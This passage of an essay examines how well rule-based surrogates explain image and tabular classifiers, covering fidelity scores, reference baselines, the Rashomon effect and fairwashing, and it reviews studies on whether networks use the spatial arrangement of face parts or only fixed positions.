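| Nursery | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Learning from the network's answers helped most on the contraception data, where the network was often wrong, and made no difference on the nursery data, where it was almost always right. The face networks were even more accurate than the nursery network.

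In the last two columns, the figures for cars are consistent with a test set containing 13 network errors, of which the label tree matched six and TREPAN five, so the difference is only one car. The nursery figures are consistent with 32 errors, and the label tree matched 28 of them without access to the network. Presumably the tree and the network learned the same misleading pattern from the same training data. Even a rule that reproduces a network's errors may therefore describe the data rather than the network.

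The remedy is to score a rule against a reference. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes

$$1 - \frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

where *D* measures disagreement with the network *f*, and *r* is a reference predictor that someone has chosen in advance. Burger works with probabilities, but for yes-or-no answers *D* is simply the share of disagreements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, and 0 means that the rule is no better than the reference. With the label rule as the reference, the AlexNet rule scores at most 0. The VGG16 rule scores 1 − 8/19 = 0.58 if VGG16 made 19 errors, 0 if it made eight, and less than 0 if it made fewer.

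### Better tests than more ordinary faces

Accurate networks make few errors, so researchers could deliberately train some to make them. For example, they could label faces as normal even when the nose and mouth are swapped. If a network learned this, Aleph should return a rule that fits both arrangements instead of the usual face rule. That would show that the method can reveal something its users did not expect. It would not show whether the rule describes the network or only its training labels, since both would contain the same flaw.

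Training a network on random labels would show whether a rule agrees with the network because it describes the network or because both predict the correct labels. The network might memorise a random label for every training image, but its answers to new images could match new random labels only about half of the time. A rule with high fidelity on the new images would then have to describe the network. Quite possibly no short rule would fit, in which case a sound method should report a kappa near 0. If it returned the usual face rule with a high score, something would be wrong with the test.

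A third option is to test on images unlike the training data. On ordinary photographs, the people and networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared were each right about 96% of the time, so a person and a network had to be both right or both wrong on at least 92% of images. On line drawings, average accuracy was 87% for people and 23% for the networks. Error consistency was close to zero, but with accuracies this far apart it couldn't have exceeded about 0.08. The gap in accuracy, which did not appear on ordinary photographs, is better evidence that the networks differ from people.

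Fidelity also depends on the mix of test images, because it is an average over them. Burger fitted simple models around 50 points on the boundary of a small classifier. The mean squared difference in probability between the models and the classifier was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the points being explained. Only about 4% of the sampled points were that close, so they had little effect on the overall mean. The estimated 91 faces with only the nose and mouth swapped are a similar share of the 1,998 Picasso test images. A rule could be wrong about the network's answer on all 91 and still have a fidelity of 95.4% if it matched the network on the rest.

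### Different rules with the same fidelity

In the earlier example with twelve arrangements, the VGG16 rule and the rule requiring an eye on each side of the nose both matched only the normal face. On such images, the two rules have the same fidelity to any network, however that network works.

Choosing between the two rules would require an image on which they differ. In a face with the mouth on the forehead, the nose is below the mouth but still has an eye on each side, so the VGG16 rule rejects the image and the eye rule accepts it. The network's answer would count against one rule but would not prove the other right, because many other rules would give the same answer.

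Statisticians call this problem the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's 2001 term for the existence of many different models that predict equally well. Vidal and Ferry describe programs that list whole collections of near-optimal decision trees or rule sets. They also note that methods for finding optimal trees and rules can produce surrogates if given a network's outputs instead of the true labels. A list of all short rules with nearly the same fidelity would be more informative than a single rule, since readers could see which conditions the rules share.

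People can also use the choice between rules to deceive. *Fairwashing* (2019) presents LaundryML, an algorithm that finds rule lists with high fidelity to an unfair model but low unfairness of their own, so that its user can publish the most convenient one. The follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), reports decision trees, rule lists and logistic regression models that were 50% less unfair than the models they supposedly explained. A company that picks both the rule and the test images can thus report an accurate fidelity figure for a misleading explanation.

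### Same answers, same reasons?

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement between two models' outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement in how the models reach those outputs. Every figure discussed so far measures external fidelity. Three recent studies tested how much can be inferred from it.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines whether a surrogate that matches a network also predicts real outcomes well. The predictions are numerical, so the paper measures agreement by R², where 1 is a perfect match. A network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92, but the actual costs with only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs predicted them better, with an R² of 0.78.

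In a second test, Eshbaugh trained models of Californian house prices on the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in this range and in the top 10%, with an R² of about 0.65. But its prediction error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 lower in the top 10%. This reversal happened because the network predicted prices less accurately in the top 10%, not because the surrogate described the network better.

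A gap like the one for insurance costs can't occur with the face rules. By the same reasoning as before, with the roles swapped, a rule's accuracy is at least its fidelity plus the network's accuracy minus one. For VGG16, that minimum is more than 98.6%. For NeSyFOLD's rules about five kinds of room, with a fidelity of 0.67 and a network accuracy of 0.85, it is only 0.52, so a rule could resemble the network and still classify rooms badly.

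Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a higher standard than agreement. They studied networks that receive a table with some labelled rows and predict the labels of the others. For one network, TabPFNv2, the proposed rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by how much attention the network's ninth layer gives to each. For another, TabICLv2, the rule is to choose the class whose average internal representation is nearest. A rule had to pass four tests:

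- Its probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's.
- Kappa between its answers and the network's is at least 0.8.
- It survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

The rules passed all four tests on 40 of 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and 43 of 49 for TabICLv2. For a third network, Mitra, the rule had a correlation of 0.89 but failed the accuracy test by 1.5 points.

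Biloš and colleagues also applied each network's rule to the other network. Applying the nearest-average rule to TabPFNv2 lowered accuracy by 33 points, and applying the vote to TabICLv2 lowered it by almost 40, although the two networks have nearly the same accuracy (0.854 and 0.864). Each rule therefore depends on something specific to its network. The face rules would probably fail this test because they would also fit other networks. VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 have the same rule, and the published error limits imply that the VGG16 rule, with its own detectors, agrees with AlexNet on at least 97.7% of the test images.

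Interventions and swaps would also work on image classifiers, but the results for tabular data don't show how a network classifies faces. The masking test in CoReX is a step towards the fourth criterion, though Finzel and colleagues switched off the filters that appear in the rules instead of keeping only those filters on.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models to find out when an open model can stand in for a closed one. They distinguished three kinds of agreement. Observational agreement means that the models give similar answers. Causal agreement means that their answers change in similar ways when a sentence is removed from the prompt. Structural agreement means that their internal responses are similar, such as which words they attend to.

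Chlenski and colleagues compared models on yes-or-no questions about short passages, measuring agreement by squared correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. The median agreement between two models was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. Agreement on effects fell to 0.168 when the researchers removed single words instead. Attention patterns agreed at 0.904 but had almost no connection with these effects (0.002). Two models can therefore have similar attention patterns and give similar answers while relying on different parts of the text.

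Part of the agreement on answers came from the labels. The two medians were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions whose correct answer was "true", but the gap disappeared among "false" ones, where they were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement on the effects of missing sentences was higher than agreement on answers.

These surrogates are other language models, not rules, so the numbers are only an analogy for faces. Researchers could apply the same check directly to faces by holding the label fixed and testing whether a rule predicts which normal faces a network accepts with less confidence. The face rules can't predict this because they give the same answer for every normal face.

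### Can anyone guarantee agreement?

A test set only samples a network's behaviour, whereas a formal guarantee would establish that *g(x)* = *f(x)* for every input *x* in some domain. Vidal and Ferry call surrogates with this property faithful. Their main example is the "born-again tree", which Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer introduced in 2020. It is the smallest single decision tree that gives the same outputs as a collection of trees for all possible inputs. Finding it is difficult, since even deciding whether a given tree matches such a collection is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

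NN2Rules produces rules that agree exactly with a neural network whose inputs are categories, such as "red" or "yellow". It finds the combinations of categories that activate each neuron, then combines these conditions layer by layer. But even a network with nine hidden neurons needed 182 rules for the car data and 12,802 for the income data. The 12,802 rules reliably give the network's answer, but there are too many for people to read as an explanation.

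A surrogate can be guaranteed to match an image classifier if the domain is small enough. *LIMEtree* (2020), like LIME, describes an image by which of its regions are visible. Ten regions give 1,024 combinations, and a decision tree with a leaf for each can match the network on all of them. The guarantee covers only these altered copies of one photograph.

A guarantee that the rule and the network agree for all pixel values would have to cover about 10 to the power of 362,500 colour images, assuming 224 by 224 pixels and 256 levels for each input value. The number of images need not rule out a guarantee, because a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. But nearly all of these images are noise, and nobody has a precise definition of the ones that show a face. The rule has the same problem, because "nose" has no definition in pixels. A proof would have to cover the detectors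 as well as the rule, and the detectors make mistakes.

Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring exact agreement only in plausible regions of the input space. The Picasso images have such a region because they are assembled from a stock of face parts. If the stock contained the parts of all 70 photographs, there would be about 80 billion ways to combine a blank face, two eyes, a nose, a mouth and an arrangement. At 10,000 images a second, checking them all would take about three months. Checking a sample takes less time but gives weaker assurance. If the 1,998 test images are a random selection, eight disagreements put the overall disagreement rate between about 0.2% and 0.8%, with 95% confidence.

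### What a surrogate is good for anyway

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference between behaviour and mechanism with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that work differently but always return the same sorted list. Someone who only wants to know the output can ignore how the programs work.

Biloš and colleagues defend their rules on similar grounds. Even after the interventions, they present the rules as simple descriptions of each network's behaviour that further tests could refute, not as claims about its internal computation. The descriptions were useful because they predicted failures. If TabPFNv2 behaves like a weighted vote, changing the labels of the rows with the most weight should mislead it, and the change did mislead it.

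The same defence applies to auditing image classifiers. Suppose a passport office uses a network to reject unsuitable photographs, and an auditor finds a rule that predicts 99% of its decisions on photographs from the office's own cameras. The auditor can use the rule to warn applicants or to discover that the network rejects photographs of people who tilt their heads, even if the network reaches its decisions in a very different way. The auditor should choose the test photographs, report fidelity separately for accepted and rejected ones, and compare the rule with the office's written requirements. If the office buys new cameras, the auditor has to measure fidelity again.

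## Does the network itself use the arrangement of the parts?

The relation "above" in the face rules comes from a hand-written formula, not from the network. Detectors locate the eyes, nose and mouth from the network's activation maps, and the formula compares their coordinates. It would give the same facts for any network whose activations reveal where the parts are, even one that never relates two parts to each other.

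Rabold and colleagues justify their use of spatial relations by pointing out that fully connected layers can encode them. They don't test whether the layers of their networks do so, and the Picasso images can be classified in an easier way.

### A network that only checks fixed places

VGG16 passes 512 activation maps of 7 by 7 cells to its first fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every cell of every map. In the earlier example face, with the nose at (112, 130) and the mouth at (112, 170), the nose lies in the fourth column and fifth row of this grid, and the mouth lies one row below it. Suppose that one map, *N*, is 1 wherever there is a nose and 0 elsewhere, and that another map, *M*, does the same for mouths. A unit in the fully connected layer could then compute

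$$N_{4,5} + M_{4,6} - 1.5$$

The unit gives a positive result only if the nose is in the centre and the mouth is at the bottom. It checks the two places separately and never compares them, but its result matches that of the VGG16 rule for all twelve arrangements. Because every Picasso image has its parts in roughly the same four places, the rule's fidelity would be just as high if VGG16 worked this way.

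ResNeXt-50 averages each map over all positions before its last layer, but this doesn't remove all information about location, so such a check may still be possible. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with one layer and one 5-by-5 filter to tell whether a patch was in the top left or the bottom right of an image. Although the network kept only the largest value in its activation map, it classified the locations perfectly.

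This is possible because images have edges. If only the weight in the filter's bottom right corner is above zero, the filter responds two cells above and two cells to the left of whatever it detects. When the object is in the top left corner of the image, that response falls outside the map, so the map's maximum stays at zero. The effect reaches much further in deeper networks. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations with a border of 128 pixels around them, and no pixel in a 224 by 224 image is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

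*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) also found a surprising amount of information about absolute position in common networks. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), this information remains after averaging because it is spread across the filters, so the pattern of active filters shows where something was.

### How to tell places from relations

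A network could also detect a fixed spacing anywhere in the image, such as a mouth about 40 pixels below a nose. A single filter that covers both parts would be enough. This spacing is a relation between parts, but a much narrower one than "above", which holds at any distance.

The table shows how three idealised networks would classify altered versions of the example face. One checks for parts in fixed places, one checks for fixed spacing between the parts, and one follows the VGG16 rule.

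| Change to the normal face | Fixed places | Fixed spacing | VGG16 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts move 32 pixels to the right | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| All distances from the nose shrink by half | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| The nose moves 48 pixels sideways | rejects | rejects | accepts |

If all the parts move together but the head stays where it is, the parts also change position relative to the head's outline. A network that accepted the face when the head moved with the parts, but not when only the parts moved, would probably be relating the parts to the head. Aleph couldn't have found that relation, because its facts don't include the head.

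Moving one part in small steps would show where the network's answer changes. Sideways steps are the most informative. Once the nose has moved 16 pixels, it is outside its column of the grid and a strict check of fixed places would reject the face, but the VGG16 rule accepts it up to 80 pixels. At 48 pixels the nose is on the cheek, and few people would call the face normal. If VGG16 also rejected it, the rule would be wrong about VGG16 outside the four usual places.

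A rejection can be hard to interpret, though, because a network might reject any face that looks unfamiliar. Kayhan and van Gemert designed a test that avoids this problem. In their training images, one class has a red square to the left of a green one and always appears at the top. The other class has the colours reversed and always appears at the bottom. One test set keeps these locations and the other swaps them. If a network doesn't use absolute location, its accuracy should be the same on both sets, and neither set contains a colour or location that is missing from training. Researchers could do the same with normal and scrambled faces on a larger canvas. This would show whether such networks rely more on arrangement or on absolute location when both are available, though not what the existing Picasso networks learned.

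Researchers could also look for the relation inside the network by training a linear detector to predict "the nose is above the mouth" from a late layer. They would have to train it only on scrambled faces. The relation holds in every normal face but only in some scrambled ones, so a detector trained on both classes might detect the network's decision instead of the relation.

Even a successful detector would be weak evidence that the network uses the arrangement of the parts. The height of the nose minus the height of the mouth is a weighted sum of position information, so the detector could compute the relation itself from a layer that encodes only where each part is.

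The stronger test is to change the activations for a normal face just enough that the detector no longer detects the nose above the mouth, while other detectors still find a nose and a mouth. If the network relies on the relation, its answer should switch to "scrambled" much more often than after equally large changes in random directions. This test is more specific than the filter masking in CoReX, which removes information about a part's presence along with its position.

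### Recognising objects without their arrangement

Geoffrey Hinton argued that pooling throws away the precise positions that a network needs to relate parts to a whole. He proposed the capsule network as an alternative, and developed it into a working system with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst in 2017. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* describes a capsule network as encoding the pose of every object, meaning its position and rotation. The network uses the pose of each part to predict the pose of the whole, and detects the whole if the predictions agree.

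In the example face, the nose predicts that the centre of the face is at the nose's own position, (112, 130). The mouth predicts that the centre is 40 pixels above itself, which is the same point. If the nose and mouth swap places, the nose predicts (112, 170) and the mouth predicts (112, 90), so the predictions disagree and no face is detected. Moving the whole face shifts all predictions equally, so they still agree. A capsule network would therefore use the arrangement by design, but Rabold and colleagues explained ordinary networks.

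Ordinary networks can recognise many objects with little information about arrangement. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches of an image without comparing distant patches. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that a BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide correctly identifies 61.28% of ImageNet photographs, choosing among 1,000 classes. With patches 9 pixels wide, the figure is still 41.38%, so small patches of fur or feathers are evidently very informative.

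Standard networks may use the arrangement of the parts even when it is unnecessary. Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested this in 2022 with whole, fragmented and "Frankenstein" silhouettes, and Baker published the data in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature* (2022). They made each Frankenstein by cutting a silhouette in half horizontally, flipping the bottom half and rejoining the pieces. According to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, these figures confused people but not the networks, which suggests that the networks were insensitive to the overall arrangement.

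Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences. But the result they question fits earlier findings. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* cites the finding that networks classified a teapot with the texture of a golf ball by its texture, and concludes that networks use local pieces of a contour but apparently not the global shape.

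### Visual anagrams

For a harder test, Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that show one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets a point for a pair only if it recognises both objects. With nine possible objects, guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs.

The table lists four of the 86 trained models tested. The number of pairs is inferred from the percentages, which are consistent with a total of 72 pairs.

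| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Convolutional, small patches only | 61.28% | 5.5% (4) |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer trained on class labels | 76.35% | 23.61% (17) |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer trained on images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% (44) |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer trained on images with text | 74.96% | 77.78% (56) |

ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, recognised only 16.67% of the pairs. SigLIP and the transformer trained on class labels have almost the same ImageNet accuracy but very different anagram scores, so ordinary accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a model uses arrangement. The kind of training matters more here than whether the network is convolutional or a transformer.

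A low score may have other causes. The anagrams are generated paintings, so a model that handles unfamiliar styles badly would misclassify many of them whether or not it uses arrangement. The scores also correlate strongly with robustness to noise (0.81), so some of the variation could reflect general robustness. But ResNet-50's activations provide more direct evidence, because two images made of the same pieces remained more similar there than two images of the same kind of object, right up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a transformer with a high score, sharing pieces no longer affected similarity by the end of the network.

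Doshi and colleagues also limited which patches could exchange information in two transformers, one layer at a time. Restricting each patch in DINOv2 to information from patches one or two steps away sharply lowered the anagram score, especially in the middle layers, while restricting it to patches further away hardly changed the score. The transformer trained on class labels depended less on exchange between distant patches. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, likewise report that the score collapses without this exchange in the middle layers.

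This is good evidence that DINOv2 combines information from distant parts of an image. But the intervention blocks all long-distance exchange at once, so it doesn't show whether the network uses any particular relation. Rearranging the pieces in the anagrams changes both the relations between parts and their positions in the image, so the anagrams don't separate the two either.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) takes a step towards separating position from content. For each patch position, it averages the activations over many images and subtracts the overall mean to get the positional component. Whatever remains in a particular image is the content. A linear detector could read a patch's coordinates from the full activations but no better than chance from the content, so the separation worked. DINOv2 kept the two-dimensional layout of the patches into deeper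 layers, while in the transformer trained on class labels the layout had collapsed to almost one dimension by the middle layers. Positions therefore stay available for longer in DINOv2, but this doesn't show whether it uses them to compute anything like "above".

### Training that requires arrangement

The anagram scores come from models that were not trained to use arrangement. The Picasso networks had to learn to use it in some form, which networks can do. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024) trained networks on patterns of four letters. In one task the classes differed only in their letters, and in another only in how the letters were laid out. They moved each pattern around the image, turned it by multiples of 90 degrees and shrank it to as little as 40% of its size.

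With enough training classes, the networks learned to match new layouts. They did just as well when the patterns were made of letters not used in training patterns. When letters and layout both distinguished the classes, the networks relied more on the layout. They could not have matched layouts by checking fixed places, because the patterns had no fixed places.

The image relation "above" could not do it either, since turning a pattern upside down reverses it. The networks must have learned something about the layout that stays the same under rotation. This may be only the overall shape that the letters form, if the layouts fill different parts of the grid. That shape would not be enough for Picasso faces, where the same four places are always filled and only the part in each place changes.

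Studies disagree about which layers of a network are most sensitive to arrangement. Jang and colleagues found that neurons in later layers of ResNet-50 were more selective for layout. *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation* (Tang, Chin and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite order for AlexNet and three other convolutional networks tested on scenes, with more sensitivity to layout in early layers and to the objects' identity in later ones. The conflict may come from their different measures. Moving an object changes many activations in an early layer because the maps are detailed, whereas Jang and colleagues looked for neurons that responded selectively to one layout. Neither measure captures the effect of arrangement on the final answer, which is what matters for the Picasso networks.

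### Recognising a person is a different task

*Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?*, a study of honeybees and wasps, describes two kinds of spatial relations distinguished in research on human vision. First-order relations are the basic order of the parts, with the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth, and are enough to detect a face. Second-order relations are small differences in the distances between parts, which help to tell one person from another. Picasso faces test only first-order relations.

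In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) studied two networks trained to identify people. They altered photographs of 48 women by changing either the spacing (the distance between the eyes or the height of the mouth) or the features themselves, inserting another woman's eyes or mouth. Changes in spacing made a bigger difference to both networks' internal representations of the faces than new features did.

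The spacing changes also altered more of the raw pixels, but Strehle and colleagues found that this did not explain the result. The networks amplified the differences in spacing but left the differences in features about as large as they were in the pixels. Jang and colleagues similarly found that networks trained on faces distinguished computer-generated faces better by spacing than by features, while networks trained on ImageNet did not.

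These results show that face networks can be sensitive to the arrangement of parts, but they support the Picasso rules less than they seem to. All the faces had their parts in the normal order, and the Picasso relations can't represent the differences in distance that these networks responded to.

Upside-down faces are a standard test in psychology. Strehle and colleagues note that earlier studies found people's sensitivity to spacing differed from their sensitivity to features only when the faces were upside down. This test would be less useful for the Picasso networks. Turning a normal face upside down puts the mouth above the nose, so the VGG16 rule rejects it, but so does a check that each part is in a fixed place.

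### Do models rely on where objects usually are?

Relations between whole objects may matter too. A rider is usually above a horse, and a model could use that to recognise either one. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect as part of a larger study of context. They measured how predictable the direction from one object to another is in ordinary photographs, sorting the directions into eight sectors. They then tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on generated scenes whose layouts ignored the usual arrangements. If the model relied on those arrangements, it should have recognised objects less often in pairs whose usual arrangement is very predictable.

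Gairola and colleagues conclude that arrangement had no measurable effect beyond that of which objects appear together. In 221 scenes with 86 pairs of objects, DINOv3 recognised 81.0% of objects in the most predictable third of pairs and 71.4% in the least predictable third. In an earlier version of the test the order was reversed, at 59.8% and 69.7%. The correlation was close to zero both times, and neither result was statistically significant. However, all the model families they tested did worse when objects appeared in unusual combinations, with gaps of 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points on ordinary photographs.

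The test for arrangement is weak, however, because some of the scenes must have shown the usual arrangement by chance. The predictability of a pair's arrangement also correlates with how strongly the two objects are associated, so the two influences are hard to separate in such a small sample. Gairola and colleagues say a direct test would show the same pair in its usual arrangement and in one that violates it, but they leave this to future work. The Picasso dataset does essentially this with the parts of a face.

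### When does a relational rule match the network?

A rule about relations is most likely to match a network's own computation if the training images leave no easier way to get the right answer. Every class must contain the same parts, and those parts must appear in many places, at many sizes and distances. The letter patterns of Jang and colleagues nearly meet these conditions. If a network trained on such images also agrees with the rule on spacings absent from its training, and changes its answer when researchers alter the relation in its activations, that is good evidence that the network uses the relation.

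The rule is unlikely to match what the network computes if texture or a single part is enough to identify the class, as it often is for ImageNet, or if the class depends on exact distances that the rule can't express. A match is also unlikely if the parts never move. AlexNet and VGG16 learned from Picasso faces with all parts in four places, and their fully connected layers have separate weights for each place. Rabold and colleagues don't mention shifting or resizing the training images. It is therefore more plausible that these two networks check fixed places, although nobody has tested this. ResNeXt-50 is harder to judge, because averaging makes such a check less direct and a filter covering most of the face could detect a fixed spacing instead.

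Retraining the networks on Picasso faces that vary in position and size would be an easy way to make the relation more useful to them. Aleph might well return the same rule even if the retrained networks worked quite differently, because its facts would hardly change.
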